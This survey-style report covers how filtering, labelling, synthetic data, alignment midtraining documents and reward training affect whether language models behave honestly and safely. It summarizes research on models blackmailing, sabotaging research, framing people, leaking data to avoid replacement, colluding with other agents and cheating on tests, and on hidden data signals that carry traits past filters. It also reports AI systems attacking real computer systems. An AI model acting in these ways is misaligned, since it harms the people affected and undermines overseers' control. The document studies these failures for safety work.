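Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of unwanted text that a filter misses by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. When the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the model became much better at predicting Spanish. Their alternative keeps the unwanted text but lets examples labelled as unwanted update only a reserved part of the network, which they delete after training. Unwanted examples that weren't labelled also mostly changed the reserved part, so the method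 tolerated errors better than filtering. In a test on Wikipedia, the alternative needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

Leakage through the filter also affects a model's dispositions. In 1,000 warranty conversations with 700 lies, a filter that catches 95% of the lies leaves 35 of them beside 300 honest replies. A model that imitates the remaining replies will be honest about 90% of the time. Reaching 99% would require catching about 99.6% of the lies. The filter is also likely to miss the subtler lies, such as half-truths about water damage.

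### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering with conditional training, which keeps all the text but labels it. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score, and began every generation with the "good" marker.

If a share $c$ of the sentences is good, the distribution that the model should learn after a "good" marker is

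$$p(y\mid\text{good})=\frac{p(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)}{P(\text{good})}=\begin{cases}p(y)/c&\text{if } y \text{ is good,}\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is exactly the distribution that filtering the same sentences would leave. But labels also let the network learn facts and vocabulary from the bad text, and see good sentences that follow bad ones. The filter in this experiment deleted whole documents, so it removed many of those transitions.

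Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens for three goals: avoiding offensive text, not revealing personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering came first or second in meeting each goal. They measured general ability by how close a model's output was to that of GPT-3 or its code-writing version, Codex, and on this measure filtering did worst for personal information and code style.

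Reward-weighted regression, which weights each sentence by $e^{r/\beta}$, improved the scores only slightly and made the models less capable. With the settings used for toxicity, a sentence that the classifier rated as certainly toxic still had 37% of the weight of a clean one, so the model continued to imitate such sentences.

Conditional training also worked better when it started earlier. For personal information, it lowered the score to 0.0013 when used throughout pretraining, but only to 0.0018 when the labels were introduced halfway through. The models were still vulnerable to hostile prompts. Another language model searching for prompts that would provoke bad output was still finding more effective ones after ten rounds. The toxicity scores came from a trained classifier, so conditional training still depended on a learned model of toxicity, even though it didn't optimize against one.

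*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) built on this idea with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers used a classifier to score web text for harm from 0 to 5, then tried several ways of handling the harmful text. They measured how often each finished model complied with harmful requests. After safety training, all the models refused nearly all of these requests, so the comparison below was made after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. From the third row on, each row adds to the one above it.

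| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding harmful text rewritten with context and warnings | 33.6% |
| Adding conversations in which an assistant refuses | 25.1% |
| Adding articles that explain why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Adding markers to harmful text | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen harmful material and so never learning how to respond to it. The result in the last row also relies on a generation method that repeatedly drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a harm marker. Adding the markers only during fine-tuning left the success rate at about 30%.

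O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for why filtering worked on biology but not here. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost any part of its training data.

### Why some bad text can help later correction

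Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested how toxic text in pretraining affects later attempts to make a model less toxic. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, so that 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then used several methods to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts the network's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text, without changing its parameters.

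The toxicity scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic at first and less toxic after every correction. Strong steering considerably reduced its general ability to predict text, but weak steering reduced it only slightly. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% and then shrank.

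The proposed explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so several of them share similar directions in its internal activity. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept by the largest absolute cosine between its direction $v_i$ and that of any other concept:

$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

In a tiny artificial network, a concept that was rare in the data was highly entangled with other concepts, and became less so as its share of the data grew. If toxicity is rare in pretraining, pushing the network away from it also disturbs unrelated concepts. In the full-sized models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from their internal activity slightly more accurately after training on 4chan.

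The 4chan text lowered toxicity by less than two points after SFT and by more than eleven after DPO. Unlike SFT, DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses, which may work better when the network more distinctly represents what it should avoid. If so, a developer planning to use preference training has more reason to keep some bad text than one relying on SFT alone.

The same doesn't seem to hold for removing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that models without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. Recognizing that a question is about medicine takes much less knowledge than answering it, which may be why filtering didn't make refusal harder to learn.

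### Unsafe behaviour from safe text

Even with a perfect filter, a model may be able to work out what the deleted text contained. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The training text states what each drug does, including its dangerous side effects. It also includes answers to questions that go from effect to drug, such as which drug lowers blood pressure. The filter removes only text that starts from a harm, such as heart failure, and names a drug that will cause it.

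With all the forbidden text deleted from its training data, a model with 135 million parameters still named a harmful drug in 30.6% of attacks that supplied the start of its answer, and in 43.2% of tests after harmless fine-tuning. It had learned from text about side effects which drug causes heart failure, and from harmless questions how to name a drug given its effect. Rewriting the forbidden text with warnings instead of deleting it gave higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Deleting every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

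A sales assistant could combine facts in the same way. If it has learned what warranties exclude and that reassured customers buy more, it can work out that lying would increase sales, even if its training data contain no lies.

Li, Tang and colleagues propose Safety Reflection Pretraining, which inserts a short verdict after every passage of roughly a hundred words. A small classifier labels the passage as safe or unsafe and names the kind of harm. After an unsafe verdict the text ends, so the model learns to stop there. Korbak and colleagues' method puts the label before the text to steer what the model writes, whereas this method puts it afterwards, so the model practises judging what it has just written. In the artificial world, the method lowered the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% and kept accuracy on harmless questions at 75.0%.

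They also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text with verdicts. It recognized 91% of unsafe responses, while a model trained on verdicts only after pretraining recognized 80%. After deliberately harmful fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to only 7%, compared with more than 75% for Maini and colleagues' model.

That result depends on the company controlling both fine-tuning and text generation, so that it can mix a few of its own examples into a customer's data and make the model begin each reply with a verdict. Without these measures, the same attack succeeded 79.5% of the time. The *Deep Ignorance* models didn't need this control because users would have had to teach them the missing biology. The verdicts left the harmful abilities in place and trained the model to stop itself, a habit that further training can remove.

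### Signals that a filter cannot read

Filtering text by its meaning relies on the assumption that harmful lessons come from text with harmful content. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait by prompting or fine-tuning it. For example, they prompted one teacher to love owls. They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers, discarded every reply that contained anything else, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The owl-loving teacher's student came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them.

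Misalignment spread in the same way even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also spread through code and through written reasoning that they had checked for correct answers and aligned content. Neither people reading the data nor language models asked to classify it could reliably find the trait.

The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on that model but not students based on Qwen2.5. The later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens the condition slightly to include "behaviourally matched" base models.

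Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher. A simple case with squared error shows the idea. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on input $x$ with respect to its parameters. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about $J_x\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces this difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J_x^\top J_x\Delta$, and

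$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J_x^\top J_x\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J_x\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument fails for a student with different starting parameters, because its derivatives are different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls.

This also explains why reading the data doesn't help. Each list of numbers looks ordinary, and only the frequencies of certain numbers in certain contexts have shifted. The shift has an effect because of how this particular network links numbers to everything else. A filter that compared the teacher's and student's probabilities could do better. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier team eliminated the effect by ignoring the tokens on which teacher and student would have predicted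 differently.

The theorem doesn't establish how far the student moves, and Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. They worked with open models of up to about 8 billion parameters and mostly used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the network's parameters. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model named them 8.9% of the time.

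How much this matters for large commercial models is therefore unclear. Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for some of their experiments, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains the models. They also produced the effect in a small image classifier, so it isn't limited to language models. Developers are most exposed to it when they train a model on filtered samples from a copy of itself, as in rejection sampling. If the sales assistant has a habit of deceiving customers, deleting its lies may not remove every trace of the habit from its other replies. Using a teacher with a different base model would avoid this particular problem.

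### What deletion leaves undecided

With a perfect filter, the training target is complete honesty on any question that has at least some honest replies in the recordings. But suppose customers also ask whether a phone is refurbished, and every recorded reply to that question is a lie. The filtered data then contain no answer to it. When a customer asks, the assistant may extend its honesty about warranties to this question, or it may fall back on sales talk from its pretraining data.

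Filtering also leaves the fewest training examples for the questions the model used to lie about most. Out of 1,000 conversations about warranties, it leaves 300, and out of 1,000 about security updates, it leaves 100. Weighting the remaining conversations can correct this imbalance, but the missing answers about refurbished phones have to come from another source. Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions because a later training stage included examples of refusals.

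## Can synthetic data supply what the available data lack?

The retailer's recordings contain no honest answer about refurbished phones, so a person or a model has to write one. Adding such answers extends the training data to responses it did not include, which reweighting the existing recordings cannot do.

Let $g$ be the distribution of the new text and $\alpha$ its share of the combined data. The model then trains on

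$$p_\alpha(y)=(1-\alpha)\,p(y)+\alpha\,g(y).$$

A response that the source never contains now has an importance weight of $p_T(y)/(\alpha\,g(y))$, which is finite as long as the generator sometimes writes it. In an earlier example, the assistant admitted to its sales instructions in 5% of the target's replies and in none of the source's. If the developer adds enough admissions to make up 1% of the data, each needs a weight of about 5. If the rest of the data already match the target, the mean squared weight is 1.16, and 10,000 examples are equivalent to about 8,600 unweighted ones. If the admissions make up 5% of the data, they need no reweighting.

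This arithmetic assumes that the generator writes the kind of admissions the developer wants. An assistant can admit to its instructions in a way that informs the customer or in one that insults the retailer, and the developer can't tell from the recordings which is better.

### What the generator, its instructions and its reviewer contribute

A language model usually writes synthetic data from instructions, and a reviewer, often the same model, then checks or rewrites the result. Let $T$ be the behaviour the developer wants, $K$ the generator, instructions and reviewer together, and $D$ the finished data. If $D$ depends on $T$ only through $K$, a standard result called the data processing inequality says that

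$$I(T;D)\le I(T;K),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A generator can turn a two-page honesty policy into a million documents. But they can't contain more information about what the retailer wants than the policy, the generator's earlier training and the reviewer's judgment already did. The million documents are still useful, because a network learns more reliably from many varied texts than from two pages.

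A reviewer that only selects responses is limited to those the generator writes. If the reviewer can also rewrite them, it acts as a second generator and doesn't have this limit.

Kutasov and colleagues changed these ingredients one at a time with Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. As the first section described, fine-tuning on responses a judge had selected for good behaviour in similar situations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%.

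While sampling the training responses, they then added a paragraph to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and removed it before training. The most effective paragraph told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly within society's rules, and leave final decisions to humans. The misbehaviour rate fell to about 3%. The assistant always did the right thing in both datasets, but it explained its ethical reasons more often with the extra paragraph. Comparisons on datasets of equal size gave similar results.

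The most efficient dataset was less like the tests. In it, the assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to shut off without human approval. The assistant asks what caused an earlier automated blackout and suggests quick automatic action only where the effects are small and reversible.

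| Training data | Misbehaviour in the three situations |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar situations, responses selected by a judge | 15% |
| The same, with the best added instructions | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' questions | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

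The advice had almost no effect without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. The instructions for the first draft already included a passage from the constitution, but the reviewer received the section relevant to the conversation. The gain may therefore come partly from better-chosen instructions and partly from revising a finished draft.

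The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also did better overall on an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour than models trained on about 30 or 85 million tokens of situations like the tests. Production models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

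A generator can also pass on unintended traits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through SFT but no reward training. It was sometimes confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both traits largely to the teacher model that had written the SFT responses. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with a different teacher's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining data may still have carried the first teacher's habits, perhaps through hidden signals like those in the owl experiment, while the new teacher's responses counteracted them.

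The generator can also change the instructions. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to produce documents meant to make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude wrote the prompts for the generator and added an unrequested exception that lets a model decline to make a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model's rate of consent to objectionable retraining then stayed at zero no matter how many documents it trained on, although the same method worked for other beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and the exception may not be the only cause, but Lundqvist could have found the exception by reading a few of the prompts.

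Synthetic data can also carry the effects of earlier reward training. Anthropic had already trained Claude Sonnet 4 with RLHF when Kutasov and colleagues used it to write and revise the advice. A model fine-tuned on that advice isn't optimized against a reward during this stage, but some of what it learns may come from the judgments used to train Claude. Engels and Nanda suggest using reward training to give a teacher model a behaviour, then training later models on the teacher's responses to pass it on.

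### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

In the advice dataset, an assistant demonstrates good judgment. Synthetic documents, written as news articles, research papers or stories, can instead describe how AI systems behave. A base model's training data includes a lot of text about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or disobey people, and this text may influence how the model behaves as an assistant.

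*Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026, tests this idea on four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model received the ordinary data. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. The third received the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents describing AI systems behaving well, and the fourth received a similar addition describing them behaving badly.

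The test consists of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help the model gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

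The researchers used several language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to produce thousands of synthetic documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles. They produced none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so those questions test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
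|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect than the filter. They often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it chooses the alternative, so they contain the comparison that the test requires. The filtered model's training data contained few examples of an AI in such a situation.

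Random guessing would produce 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't necessarily reflect a strong disposition to misbehave. Some of the change may therefore come from the documents teaching a small model to tell the two options apart. The held-out questions make simple memorization unlikely, but they are quite close to the documents because they have the same format as the other questions, the same model wrote them, and they cover similar risks.

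All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with data that included about 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 safety comparisons. On the questions with matching documents, and with a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. That second model had scored slightly better before SFT and DPO. The researchers attribute the decline to the safety examples being mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, not about AI systems seeking power.

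The documents also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of base training. One version of the model was trained this way on 500 million tokens of them, mixed with an equal amount of other text. After SFT and DPO, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on ten times as many document tokens throughout. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing base model. The models with added documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

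### A test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a larger trial of the same documents. The researchers took a base model the size of o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI and another on the same amount about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. They left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

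On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for improvement.

The order disappeared on tests that resembled the documents less. In seven conversational tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations likely to provoke deception, the two models trained on documents usually scored about the same. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the model trained on aligned documents did better, and a benchmark about concern for people's long-term interests, where the model trained on misaligned documents did better. Both models did at least as well as the model trained without documents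 on all seven tests.

In the agentic tests, the models either carried out tasks that gave them opportunities to break rules secretly or attempted programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on aligned documents was the best of the three at not falsifying logs or colluding with another AI agent, but the worst on a task that involved checking long documents.

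| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late versions | 340 million tokens |
| Other text in the same stage | Yes | No |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Choices between two actions | The same choices, plus conversations and agentic tasks |

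The two experiments don't contradict each other on the test they share. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from OpenAI's additional tests, which nobody has run on the smaller models. Those models could not have managed the agentic tasks anyway.

Too little text is a less likely explanation for the weaker effect, since 500 million tokens were enough in the late versions of *Alignment Pretraining*. But a larger model trained on more text about AI might need more documents, a possibility OpenAI lists. The later training probably matters more. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code gives a model long practice at solving problems but no reason to use what it learned about AI systems. The documents also came without any example conversations in which the assistant behaved as they described.

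Training on documents about misaligned AI did not always have a lasting bad effect. After SFT and DPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model that had been given these documents throughout its training made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, although adding them late in base training could cause a lasting increase in such choices. The o4-mini-sized model trained on them still did worst of the three on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the conversational tests. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misalignment of either kind may make the subject more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later, much as the 4chan text made toxicity easier to correct. OpenAI also raises the possibility that documents about AI safety help a model detect when it is being tested.

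### Documents combined with demonstrations

Anthropic's experiments with documents had better results on agentic tests. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when a situation differs from a model's safety training, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave. In a test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI another name, which fits this idea.

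They therefore trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or dealing with criticism in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts as it did so. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents lowered the misbehaviour rates by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The blackmail rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

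Kutasov and colleagues also converted the documents into conversations with the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations. They suggest that models acquire facts mainly from documents in pretraining and learn from conversations how to use them. But a model can know what the constitution says about Claude without acting on it. After this training, a model's answer to "what does Claude think" still differed from its answer to "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

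The effect of the documents survived later reward training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them already trained on the constitutional documents, on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that began with better behaviour kept their advantage, and reinforcement learning added to the gains from the documents. At OpenAI, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers mostly erased the effect of the company's documents. This suggests that the effect lasts better when later training rewards the same behaviour, although the two companies also used different models and documents.

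Kutasov and colleagues state that their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training". If a set of tasks rewards cheating, for example, they don't expect documents or advice to stop a model from learning to cheat.

In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, two models learned different values from identical conversations. The researchers also measured how much the documents and the conversations each contributed. Models trained only on the documents extended the intended value to art, transport or politics less reliably than models trained on both. The documents supplied a reason for the preferences, and the conversations gave the model practice in expressing them.

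Their more realistic test makes the model an email agent at a company. It discovers from the messages that it may be replaced, which it can prevent by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The researchers wrote a specification explaining why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a good goal doesn't justify harmful means. They trained two open models on documents about the specification and then on simple conversations that followed it. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

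What the developers put in the specification also affected the result. When it contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Explaining the reasons for the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead reduced it to 12%, with the same generator and the same total amount of text.

The documents helped less when the models were trained on more conversations. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer conversations for a similar result. But with the largest sets of conversations, Qwen3-32B with written reasoning came close to zero misbehaviour whether or not it was trained on the documents. The test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference, or enough good demonstrations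 may make the documents unnecessary. Either way, demonstrations for every situation are hard to collect, and the documents would be most valuable where demonstrations are scarce.

### Conflicting examples and undemonstrated rules

Real fine-tuning data contain mistakes, and some will contradict the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) examines what happens when they do, using an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing work fairly among qualified crews. The charter never mentions price. Another set describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew.

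The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the price favored the same crew, and tested it on assignments in which they favored different crews. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about prices chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined which rule the model followed when the demonstrations were consistent with both.

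The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Results were similar for smaller models.

An ideal learner would probably also let 164 examples outweigh 190 million tokens. The other 98% of the assignments fit both motives equally well, so they provide no evidence for either. Suppose a price-driven dispatcher would make the choice shown in each conflicting example 99% of the time, and a charter-following one 1% of the time. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of price by 99, and fifty of them multiply the odds by about $10^{100}$. Hardly any prior belief could withstand that. The documents can determine how a model interprets ambiguous data, but they can't make it disregard clear and consistent data.

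Leftover lies could therefore undo the effect of documents about honesty. In the earlier warranty example, a filter that caught 95% of the lies left them in about 10% of the remaining conversations. Unlike the ambiguous assignments, the honest warranty replies would push the assistant toward honesty. But if the only recorded replies about refurbished phones are a few lies the filter missed, the assistant may well follow those lies instead of the documents.

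Such a failure would be hard to detect by asking the model about its values. After training on the 2% of conflicting examples, the model trained on the charter could still state the charter's rules, and its answers endorsed them about as strongly as before. A sales assistant could similarly endorse honesty when asked and then lie about a phone.

Even with perfect fine-tuning data, the documents only partly taught rules that the data never demonstrated. In another experiment, every assignment followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses never affected the outcome. GLM-4.5-Air applied those two clauses correctly 53% of the time when trained on documents about the charter, and 19% without them. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed a dispatcher applying the two clauses with documents that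 only described them. Much of what the documents taught therefore came from worked examples, which a developer can write only for situations somebody has thought of.

In a test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of its rules made the models worse at following rules that appeared only in the documents. The evidence from these experiments is limited because most conditions involved a single training run, the tasks are simple, and companies may have better unpublished methods.

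Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. The researchers gave a different model, Gemma 4 26B, the same kind of ambiguous assignments. The documents raised its rate of following the charter by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. It is unclear whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

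Anthropic has used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. But seven months after that work appeared, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

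## Can reward training reach behaviour that the data do not contain?

Reward training doesn't need a recorded honest reply about refurbished phones, but the judge can only reward replies the assistant produces. If the assistant never tells the truth about refurbished phones during training, it can become honest about them only by generalizing from other questions.

### The coverage profile

How much sampling a model needs depends on how often it already produces the right responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile. For a target policy $\pi_T$ and a model $\hat\pi$, it is

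$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_T\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

The ratio is the importance weight with the model as the source. The profile is the share of the target's responses that the target produces at least $N$ times as often as the model does. A low value means good coverage. In the example about security updates, the weights were 0.47, 3.50 and 25.9, so the profile is 0.57 at $N=3$, 0.26 at $N=10$ and zero at $N=30$.

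Best-of-N samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, its success rate falls short of the target's by $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. For example, if each prompt has one right response and the target always gives it, the ratio is 1 divided by the model's probability of that response. If that probability is above $1/N$, then $N$ samples find the response at least 63% of the time, and $3N$ samples at least 95%. If it is far below $1/N$, then $N$ samples will almost certainly miss it. How coverage affects reward training is less well understood, though some form of coverage seems to be necessary there too.

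A model's prediction loss can be misleading about its coverage. Suppose model A gives the right response a probability of 0.1 on every prompt. Model B gives it a probability of 0.9 on nine prompts out of ten and one in a million on the rest.

| | KL from target | Success in one attempt | Success with Best-of-100 | $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.30 | 10% | over 99.9% | 0 |
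| Model B | 1.48 | 81% | 90% | 0.10 |

Model B has the lower loss but is the worse starting point for Best-of-100. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio, while the coverage profile measures how often the ratio is large. If a rare response is missing from the training data, a model may give it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model has lost only that one response.

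The KL divergence also grows with response length. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence rose in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. During training, coverage sometimes worsened while the KL divergence kept falling, so a developer who picks the version with the lowest loss may pick a poor starting point for later sampling.

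A model's coverage comes from its training data. Next-token training tends to produce a model that covers its data well, but that model can't be expected to cover a task that the data don't. Reward training therefore still requires suitable data, but at an earlier stage.

### Sampling from an improving model

Best-of-N always samples from the same model, while reward training samples from a model that has already learned from earlier samples. Suppose the assistant answers honestly about refurbished phones with probability 0.0001. The developer then needs $\log 0.05/\log 0.9999\approx30{,}000$ samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one honest reply.

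Now suppose the developer samples replies in groups of four, keeps the best of each group, fits the model exactly to the replies kept, and repeats the process. A group yields a lie only if all four replies are lies, so the probability of honesty after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t=1-(1-p_{t-1})^4=1-(1-p_0)^{4^t}.$$

Eight rounds of choosing among four replies therefore have the same effect as choosing once among 65,536. The last column below shows how many samples each round needs, on average, to keep 100 honest replies.

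| Round | Probability of honesty afterwards | Samples for 100 honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 63,000 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 4,100 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 1,200 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 500 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 400 |

The eight rounds take about 1.3 million samples, three quarters of them in the first round. A single round of Best-of-65,536 would need about 6.6 million to yield 100 honest replies. One round of strict filtering is simpler, and it is enough for a single question with a pass-or-fail judge that can recognize honesty. The developer keeps only the 100 honest replies from the first million samples and fits the model to those.

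Repeating the sampling and training helps more when the model learns from many questions at once. As the assistant becomes more honest about warranties, its chance of being honest about refurbished phones may rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100. About 300 samples would then give a 95% chance of at least one honest reply. Sampling a dataset once from the original model doesn't provide this benefit.

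If the initial probability is zero, the formula gives zero after every round. Chance in sampling can also reduce a small probability to zero. With only 1,000 groups in the first round, there is a 67% chance that none contains an honest reply, and a model fitted exactly to the replies kept would then never give one. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes both limits for ordinary reward training. Real networks rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but a response that would appear once in a trillion samples is also unreachable in practice.

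### Repeated curation as reward optimization

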